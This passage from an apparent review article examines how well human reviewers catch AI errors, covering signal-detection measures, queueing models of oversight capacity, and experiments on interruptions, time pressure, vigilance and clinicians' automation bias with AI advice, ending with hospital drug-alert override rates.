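| Unhurried | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hurried, rejects only on strong evidence | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Hurried, tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Approves half unread, checks the rest as before | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The two hurried reviewers miss the same number of errors, and only the share of correct outputs they reject distinguishes them. One can still recognise an error but wants stronger evidence before rejecting an output, and might respond to new instructions or a less demanding deadline. The other is guessing and can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, so they need more time, better evidence or training. The reviewer who skips half the outputs seems to have got worse on both measures, though they judge as well as ever when they look. The skipping would show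 up in time stamps but not in H and F alone.

A high threshold for rejecting outputs can be the right one. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a missed error does nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, and correct decisions carry no extra reward. If one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer should reject whenever the evidence fits a wrong output better than a correct one. If the system improves to one error in a thousand, the reviewer should reject only when the evidence fits a wrong output at least 111 times better. A reviewer who raises the threshold this way will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

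To calculate d′ and c, researchers need a test set with plenty of known errors. If the set has only four, a reviewer who catches them all has a hit rate of 100 per cent, which makes d′ infinite, so statisticians apply a small correction that lowers the hit rate to 90 per cent.

### How other models treat the reviewer

When an AI agent is about to do something irreversible, human oversight depends on a person answering in time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) is a framework for turning legal duties into checks that run inside an agent's software. It compares the expected wait for a human decision with the time in which someone can still undo the action. On this view, human oversight is "a measurable property of the queueing system". In Besanson's example, software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for a manager's decision and refuses the order if the manager hasn't decided within 600 seconds.

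The reviewer with 12 outputs an hour and no interruptions would fail this test, because an order would wait 16 minutes on average and then take another four to review, which is twice the ten-minute limit. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average wait to about 46 seconds. Comparing averages isn't enough, because if one reviewer received eight orders an hour, the average decision would take 8.6 minutes, including the wait, but about 31 per cent would take longer than ten minutes.

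Besanson wants the software to refuse a request when no reviewer answers, because approving by default would remove oversight when reviewers are busiest. That is sensible for a purchase order, but on a hospital ward, refusing a treatment because the doctor was on the phone could do as much harm as approving the wrong one.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study software that decides some cases itself and sends the risky ones to experts. They prove that the best cut-off for sending a case rises as the experts' backlog grows, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer skips more. They also prove that if the cases that safety rules reserve for people arrive faster than the team can handle them, no policy can both follow the rules and keep the queue from growing for ever.

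The paper's simulation has ten cases arriving each minute and five experts who can each handle 1.2 a minute. The paper puts the team's capacity at 7.5 cases a minute, although five times 1.2 is six. Either way, the team can't review everything. A short queue can be a bad sign. A fixed cut-off produced the shortest average queue, 0.2 cases, but a severe error rate of 41 per cent. The best policy had a queue of about six cases and an error rate of 2.5 per cent.

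Wang and Rachev state that their model assumes human service is "perfect and constant", meaning that experts handle every case they receive correctly throughout a shift. Their hard limit is therefore optimistic. A team could stay within it and still let errors through because its members were tired or hurrying.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. Accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up, then falls with each further case. In one example, it starts at 80 per cent, peaks at 90 and falls towards 60. Software that took this pattern into account when sharing out work got more images right than software that assumed the reviewer's accuracy was constant. But the reviewer was a program that made random errors at the modelled rate, and the simulation did not include interruptions or recovery during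 a session.

The results of all these models follow from their assumptions, not from measurements of people. The error figures above depend on a made-up value of 0.5 for κ. Researchers could estimate κ by varying how long reviewers get to find known errors.

There is some evidence that less time makes reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Patent examination is much slower than a four-minute check, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

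## Experiments on interruption, time pressure and long watches

The queueing calculations include only the time lost to interruptions. Experiments can test whether interruptions also cause mistakes. In tasks with a fixed order of steps, people often resume at the wrong step after an interruption, but doctors diagnosing written cases mostly just take longer when interrupted. Tight time limits have lowered accuracy in several experiments but not all. People also miss more signals when signals are rare.

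### How an interruption makes people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain what happens to an unfinished task. A goal, in their sense, is an intention to do something, such as order a blood test. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. In simplified form, the activation m of a goal is

m = ln(n/√T)

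where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, T is its age and ln is the natural logarithm. During an interruption, T grows while n stays the same, so the goal fades. If one goal is four times as old as another, the person must have called it to mind twice as often for the two to be equally active. Other goals compete with it, including those of the interrupting task, and the person may retrieve the wrong one.

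A cue can remind a person of the right goal, but only if they linked the cue to the goal before leaving the task and the cue is still there when they return. Altmann and Trafton therefore emphasize the seconds between an alert and the interruption, such as while a phone is ringing. A doctor could use those seconds to put the cursor on the next blank line of the order form. The cursor won't help if the alert has replaced the form on the screen.

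In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions about a letter and a digit on a screen, in the order spelled out by the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it. About every six steps, the student had to type a short code before carrying on.

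Typing four characters took students 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, they chose the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent on later steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds and raised the rate of wrong steps from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. When students chose the right step, they were no more likely than usual to make the wrong decision on it. The step after the four-character code took only slightly longer than usual, at 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73.

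Fading alone can't explain these errors, because the shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about the current step keeps the next one active, and that even a brief shift of attention removes this support.

Longer interruptions tend to disrupt work more. Hodgetts and Jones found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing a Procedural Task*, people resumed at the wrong step 22.3 per cent of the time after long interruptions and 6.8 per cent after short ones. According to *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, various studies have found that people resume more slowly and make more errors after long interruptions, which researchers often attribute to the goal having more time to fade.

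Many experiments have found that interruptions cause delays but no extra errors. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reported this result for tasks of only three or four steps. Altmann and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used richer displays, which may have let people work out where they had stopped.

People also adapt to frequent interruptions, but they work more slowly. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep task*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared groups of students on a five-step task. Students interrupted 24 times in a session resumed at the wrong step 13.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for those interrupted 214 times. But the frequently interrupted group was slower even when nothing interrupted them, taking 1.46 seconds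 a step against 1.05. Radović and colleagues think these students were constantly preparing for the next interruption. If reviewers do the same, they lose time in a busy office between phone calls as well as during them.

### Why doctors' diagnoses held up

Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, expected interruptions to cause wrong diagnoses. In three experiments in Saudi Arabia, they asked residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) to diagnose written cases based on real patients, and randomly assigned some of the residents to be interrupted.

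| | Puzzles | Colleagues' questions | Colleagues' questions and time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 42 | 78 | 30 |
| Cases per resident | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Average score with interruptions | 0.88 out of 2 | 0.95 out of 2 | 0.42 out of 1 |
| Average score without | 0.91 out of 2 | 0.94 out of 2 | 0.37 out of 1 |
| Seconds per case with interruptions | 388 | 699 | 98 |
| Seconds per case without | 319 | 505 | 82 |

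In the puzzle experiment, the software interrupted every other case after 15 seconds with a word puzzle or an anagram, then showed the whole case again. Being able to reread the case may have made recovery too easy, so Alajaji and colleagues moved the interruption to the middle of each case, between the patient's history and the test results, and didn't let residents go back. They also replaced the puzzles with questions a doctor might get at work, such as an intern asking whether new information about another patient makes the working diagnosis less likely. For the third experiment, they added messages telling both groups that they were behind schedule, whatever their real speed.

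None of the differences in score was statistically significant, and the only significant difference in time was between 699 and 505 seconds. Alajaji and colleagues don't specify whether the 699 seconds include answering the questions, so some of that difference may be the length of the interruptions.

The experiment with colleagues' questions and no time pressure was too small to rule out a harmful effect. Its reported averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 0.15 points to a gain of about 0.17. A loss of 0.15 would be roughly a sixth of the score, which would matter in a hospital. For the experiment with time pressure, the largest plausible loss is smaller, at about 0.03 points out of 1. *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger study, which tested 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians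 on 20 cases each. It also found no loss of accuracy, and interruptions added only about eight seconds to the response time.

Residents may have coped with interruptions by thinking of a likely diagnosis early. In one case, a woman has lost weight, feels constantly hot and has become anxious. A doctor who suspects an overactive thyroid can remember that one idea instead of a dozen separate facts during an interruption. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* offers some support, because its participants seemed to remember part of what they had read before an interruption, and their choices were no worse overall. However, early diagnosis should help experienced doctors most, and Alajaji and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior residents.

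The length of the interruptions is a less convincing explanation. Three seconds of typing disrupted the students in the UNRAVEL task, and writing an answer to a colleague takes longer.

The kind of task probably matters more. The UNRAVEL students had to remember which step came next, and interruptions increased only their errors in the order of steps. In the diagnosis experiments, the software brought up each page and asked for an answer at the end, so the residents had no sequence to remember. If this explanation is right, interruptions should do little harm to someone judging a single AI output on one screen, but more to someone working through a list of checks from memory, or to the doctor who left a test order half finished to answer a sepsis alert.

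The experiment also took place in a computer room, not on a ward. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that written interruptions lack the emotional stress of real ones, and that some residents may have tried unusually hard because they were in the middle of their examinations and in "exam mode". But a study of on-call radiologists at the University of Utah produced a similar pattern. Typical interruptions didn't reduce accuracy, but the radiologists spent longer on each case and looked at different things.

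Longer reviews can still lead to errors indirectly. Suppose a reviewer receives 12 outputs an hour and needs four minutes to check each. If interruptions lengthened every review by 38 per cent, the difference between 505 and 699 seconds, each hour's outputs would take 66 minutes to check. The reviewer would then have to let the queue grow or shorten the checks.

### Time limits and the feeling of being rushed

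Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found one of the largest reported effects of a time limit in *The PERFORM Study*. They gave 24 obstetrics and gynaecology residents in Italy 60 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, 40 without a time limit and 20 with one. The residents got 73.2 per cent right without the limit and 49.6 per cent with it.

Some of this drop probably occurred because the timed questions were different from the untimed ones and harder. Eight AI language models took the same test, and their scores also fell, from 76.9 to 67.5 per cent, though time pressure is unlikely to make a model do worse. Martinelli and colleagues corrected for difficulty by multiplying the residents' timed score by 1.139, the ratio of the models' two scores. This raised the residents' score to 56.5 per cent and reduced the drop from 24 percentage points to about 17. The correction is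 rough, since a question can be hard for a model and easy for a resident.

Every examination question has an agreed answer, so a test like this can measure how well people use their knowledge in a fixed time. But it can't show what a hurried doctor would do on a ward, where they could order another test, ask a colleague or put off the decision, and would have no list of possible answers.

In *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*, Hooftman, Olson and colleagues rotated the same cases between short and generous time limits to avoid comparing unequal questions. The 42 American residents got 39.4 per cent right under the short limit and 47.2 per cent under the generous one. On some cases, the researchers also told them that time was short, whether or not it was. This made the residents feel more rushed and less confident but had no clear effect on accuracy. The timer cut off their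 reading in 28 per cent of cases under the short limit and 8 per cent under the generous one. Much of the harm may therefore have come from not finishing the case, a problem that requires more time rather than calmer surroundings.

Other experiments found that the feeling of pressure was enough to cause errors. Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues told senior residents at three Saudi hospitals that they were falling behind, regardless of their real pace (*Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*). These residents made on average 37 per cent more errors than residents who got no such message. A follow-up, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018), found that residents under pressure reported more stress and thought of fewer possible diagnoses. However, when Monteiro and colleagues only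 told doctors to work quickly, the doctors sped up from 73 to 55 seconds a case without losing accuracy.

Case difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. Hooftman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which residents given 30 minutes for 25 cases did as well as residents given 40 minutes for 20. They suggest that those residents recognised many of the easier cases at once, whereas the cases in their own experiment were deliberately difficult. Alqahtani and colleagues found that time pressure did harm only when cases weren't too difficult and doctors had an intermediate level of experience. They found this by dividing up the data after the experiment, so it needs to be tested in a new one.

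None of these doctors was checking AI advice. Martinelli and colleagues estimate that AI would improve first-year residents' performance by 29.7 per cent, but the residents and the models took the test separately. Residents would gain less if they also accepted the models' wrong answers or had no time to read the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues varied the time pressure on people solving logic puzzles with AI advice, and found that pressure changed which forms of advice helped most. To apply the method to medicine, researchers would have to give doctors right and wrong advice on the same cases, with and without a time limit.

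### Long watches and rare signals

A person who watches an AI system that acts by itself may have too little to do. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed more submarines as a watch went on. In experiments he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this fall in detection over a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. The decrement disappeared when Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

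Researchers still disagree about why performance declines during long watches. Many think that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras argued in 2011 that people instead get used to the task and stop actively pursuing it. Altmann and colleagues explain that, on this account, an interruption can help because the person has to reactivate the task afterwards. William Helton and Paul Russell tested this idea in 2012 and did not find the benefit.

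Researchers also disagree about what declines during a long watch. Watchers might become worse at telling signals from non-signals, which would lower d′, or they might want stronger evidence before they respond, which would raise the threshold c. In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of the evidence for a fall in d′ is unreliable, because watchers in modern experiments raise hardly any false alarms. When false alarms are already close to zero, a higher threshold can't reduce them much further, so the standard formula can show a fall in d′ even if only the threshold has changed.

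Even in short sessions, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had participants look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

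Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that some of these misses were slips of the finger. People who had pressed "no" many times in a row pressed it again before they could stop themselves, and the effect almost vanished when they could correct their last answer. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with more realistic X-ray images still found many misses even when people could correct their answers.

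If the effect carries over to AI oversight, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve, but the total number that get through could still fall. At the miss rates in the baggage task, a reviewer checking 10,000 outputs would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors from a system that is wrong once in ten outputs, and 30 of the 100 errors from a system that is wrong once in a hundred. The better system would still be safer, although its reviewer would catch only 70 errors, compared with 840 for the other system.

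### From the laboratory to the workplace

Tight control makes these experiments good at showing cause, but it also makes them less realistic. Participants usually know they are being tested, and they can devote an hour to a task that a worker does all day between other duties. Both probably make people perform better than they would at work. Inexperience could have the opposite effect, since a student who learned a sequence of steps ten minutes ago may lose their place more easily than a nurse who has followed the same routine for years.

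Errors are also unrealistically common in laboratory experiments. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to steer while watching for aircraft that would come too close. In one experiment, 46 of the 80 aircraft in each 14-minute session came too close, about one every 18 seconds, and the automatic warning system was wrong a quarter of the time. Researchers need many events to get usable data from a short session, but people who expect a problem every 18 seconds are unlikely to stop looking for one.

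Hiding test cases in normal work avoids this problem. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe did this in a 2013 study of breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 sets of images with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12 per cent.

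## Experiments on people checking AI advice

Experiments on AI advice usually give people a single task, enough time and no distractions. Even then, doctors follow many of the AI's errors, including some they would have avoided without it. They are unlikely to do better on a busy ward, so these results suggest an upper limit on how well reviewers with other work to do can catch AI errors.

### Wrong labels on medical images

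In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
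|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

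A rating one step too high also counts as wrong, so not every wrong rating is a missed cancer. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 mislabelled mammograms unaided. If those images were harder than the rest, their difficulty caused part of the drop, not the AI.

A Swedish experiment did measure how people performed without AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, for 30 seconds each. They then repeated the photographs in a new order, with suggestions from an invented AI that was wrong about three. Those three were indeed harder, as people working unaided got 41 per cent of them right, compared with 67 per cent of the other 18.

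Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 41 to 25 per cent, and right suggestions raised it from 67 to 83 per cent. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience also became less accurate on the three photographs, falling from 56 to 36 per cent. People who had answered correctly unaided and then saw a wrong suggestion switched to a wrong answer in 174 of 322 instances (54 per cent).

People can also agree with a wrong AI by making the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations, while in the rest the assistant ran hidden in the background. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion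 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent if not, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Because doctors often matched wrong suggestions they hadn't seen, a study that counted every match as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

The type of error also matters. A doctor can inspect and dismiss a harmless spot that an AI marks, but nothing on the screen draws attention to a tumour it misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cases.

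Experienced readers seem less likely to be misled when AI marks an abnormality that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experience helps.

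### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which may make the mistake more persuasive than a wrong label alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

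The doctors who received faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases in the group with faulty recommendations, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group.

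These averages probably understate how much a faulty recommendation harms the judgement of a doctor who reads it. Half of the recommendations for the group given faulty advice were sound, and only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But both groups had access to AI, so the trial shows that faulty advice is worse than sound advice, not whether it is worse than no advice.

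Training evidently didn't protect these doctors, but a warning about specific answers may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these warnings (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

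The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Several models can make the same real mistake, and the light might then be green for a wrong answer.

### An AI that kept getting worse

Reviewers may also need to notice when a whole system has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 German-speaking participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a system. Participants were told that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

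The researchers had edited the system's answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where the system's advice was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so the 42 per cent of answers that participants got wrong in the last block were those where they accepted the advice.

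In the first block, participants scored below the 90 per cent they would have achieved by accepting all of the system's advice. In the later blocks, they did better than the system but worse than people who judged the recordings unaided.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about the same amount. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

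The published procedure doesn't include feedback on whether an answer was right, so participants could check the system only against their own hearing. They rated their own listening skill, and 46 per cent of them reported no professional experience. A cardiologist who later sees an ultrasound scan of the same heart has a much better chance of noticing that the AI is failing.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

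Half the participants in the heart-sound trial had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing*. It is meant to make people think about a case first, so that they treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence. The safeguard in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is similar, in that reviewers record their own view first.

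Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help in this trial. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52 per cent right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent. The change across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but given the reported averages and standard deviations, the last-block gap could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

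Unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, even when the picture didn't match the sound, so tiredness and the mismatched pictures probably don't explain the drop. People had formed reasonable judgements and then gave some of them up. Hedman's participants had also judged every eardrum unaided before they saw the AI's suggestions, although the new order may have made it hard to remember their first answers.

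However, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when they came first. The heart-sound system gave only a one-word answer, so there may have been less influence for an early judgement to protect against. More deference also doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy, because deferring to a system that is usually right can improve a doctor's results.

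Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging first may still be worth doing to keep doctors in practice. But it makes each diagnosis take longer, which matters most in a department already near full capacity.

### Errors in AI-written drafts

When an AI summarizes a document, the reviewer may see only the summary. A doctor can question an impossible dose in a patient summary, but can't notice that an allergy is missing without already knowing about it or opening the full record.

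*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test of how well radiologists find errors planted in 200 ordinary reports, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 per cent of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0 per cent. The reports weren't AI-written drafts, and the readers' job was to find errors. A doctor who has to sign a draft at the end of a shift may read it less suspiciously.

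*From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 paper on training doctors to use AI note-taking tools, criticizes studies of these tools in clinics for mostly measuring documentation time and workload rather than whether clinicians catch the errors.

Human checking can work well for some kinds of draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

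Omissions are common in AI summaries. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that searches for facts missing from AI-written accounts of hospital stays. Two clinicians separately checked the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries. They agreed on at least one important omission in 24 of the summaries. At least one of them considered 141 omissions important, but they agreed on only 71 of these. A miss rate is harder to define for omissions than for errors such as a wrong dose, because doctors can reasonably disagree about what a summary should include.

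The medical information service epocrates describes a similar pattern in MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts hospital summaries overnight. Missing information was the most common problem, at 25 per cent, followed by factual mistakes at 20 per cent and made-up content at 2 per cent. Some missing events happened after the tool wrote the draft, and some missing test results were stored outside the notes it used. A doctor who had been with the patient that morning could add them, but a colleague covering the shift might not know to look for them.

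Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents at the hospital system edited a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries, and that the senior doctors who read the summaries next flagged more inaccuracies in them. The second review evidently caught errors that the first had missed, though the senior doctors may also have read AI drafts more critically. NYU Langone responded by linking each fact in a summary to its source. The links make it quicker to check what the summary contains, but there is no link for a fact that the AI left out.

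### When a person and an AI do better together

AI advice has improved results in large trials of cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence, including MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two readings, and had less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI and 40.4 per cent without.

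These trials show that doctors can do better with AI than without it, but they didn't test AI alone, so they can't show that the combination beats both. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment they cite, people identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

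A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore the advice. Someone who knows birds can spot an odd suggestion and still accept help with an unfamiliar species. Hedman's participants had less to contribute. They got 64 per cent of the eardrums right alone and 75 per cent with AI. The invented AI scored 86 per cent, so most of them would have done better by following it more often.

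People can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked on difficult cases. Sánchez reports that these doctors scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that doctors often reject correct suggestions because they prefer their own first impressions. If so, warning the doctors in Goh's study to trust AI less would not have improved their scores.

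Tasks also differ in how easily people can check the advice. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot the AI has marked, but verifying a diagnosis from a written case may take a long chain of reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

### Frequent errors and quiet rooms

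Most of these experiments make the AI wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Its suggestions were wrong for 30 per cent of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set, and for half of the heart sounds and half of the cases seen by the group given faulty advice in Pakistan. Results at such error rates are a poor guide to the net effect of a system in use. In Hedman's experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. If those effects were the same at other error rates, advice would help overall whenever it was right more than half the time.

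The share of AI mistakes that people catch might differ between experiments and everyday work. When errors are rare, reviewers may miss a larger share of them, as radiologists did with cancers hidden in their normal workload. But doctors who use a tool for months can learn where it tends to fail, and they can examine the patient or order another test. Participants in the image experiments had neither advantage. Researchers also chose the AI's mistakes in those experiments, and these could be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

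The workload in these experiments was mostly light. The doctors in Cusacovich's study worked from home and were told to find a quiet place where nobody would interrupt them. The participants in Schlicker's study wore headphones in a quiet room and could replay each heart sound as often as they liked.

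## Alerts, alarms and interruptions in hospitals

Hospital staff rarely work in the quiet conditions that most experiments on AI advice provided. Prescribing software shows them alerts, bedside monitors sound alarms, and colleagues and patients interrupt them. Most research on these demands concerns software that follows fixed rules, not AI. It shows how much can compete for reviewers' attention, but seldom whether the alerts and alarms they dismissed mattered.

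In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) want researchers to treat alerts from health records and alarms from monitors separately, because they have different sources and call for different actions. Interruptions by people differ from both, since changing software or sensors would not stop a colleague from asking a question.

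### Where the 49 to 96 per cent figure comes from

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record. It may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic or that two drugs interact. The system logs whether the doctor changed the order or overrode the warning, so researchers can count overrides without observing doctors at work.

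Articles on alert fatigue often state that doctors override 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review that van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. She and her co-authors found 17 papers from before 2005, only nine of which gave numbers.

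The bottom of the range matches a Boston teaching hospital where doctors overrode 49 per cent of alerts about definite allergies at first and 73 per cent five years later. The top matches alerts about moderately serious interactions in Boston primary care. Some results in the review were lower: at one hospital, doctors overrode only 27 per cent of alerts about serious overdoses. The range therefore describes the spread among a few early systems, but it has since been cited differently. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, apply it to interaction alerts alone and credit a different study.

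A later review of 23 studies found almost the same range of override rates, from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Recent counts still vary widely. Emergency doctors in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* overrode 64 per cent of 102,887 alerts. Prescribers at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9 per cent of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

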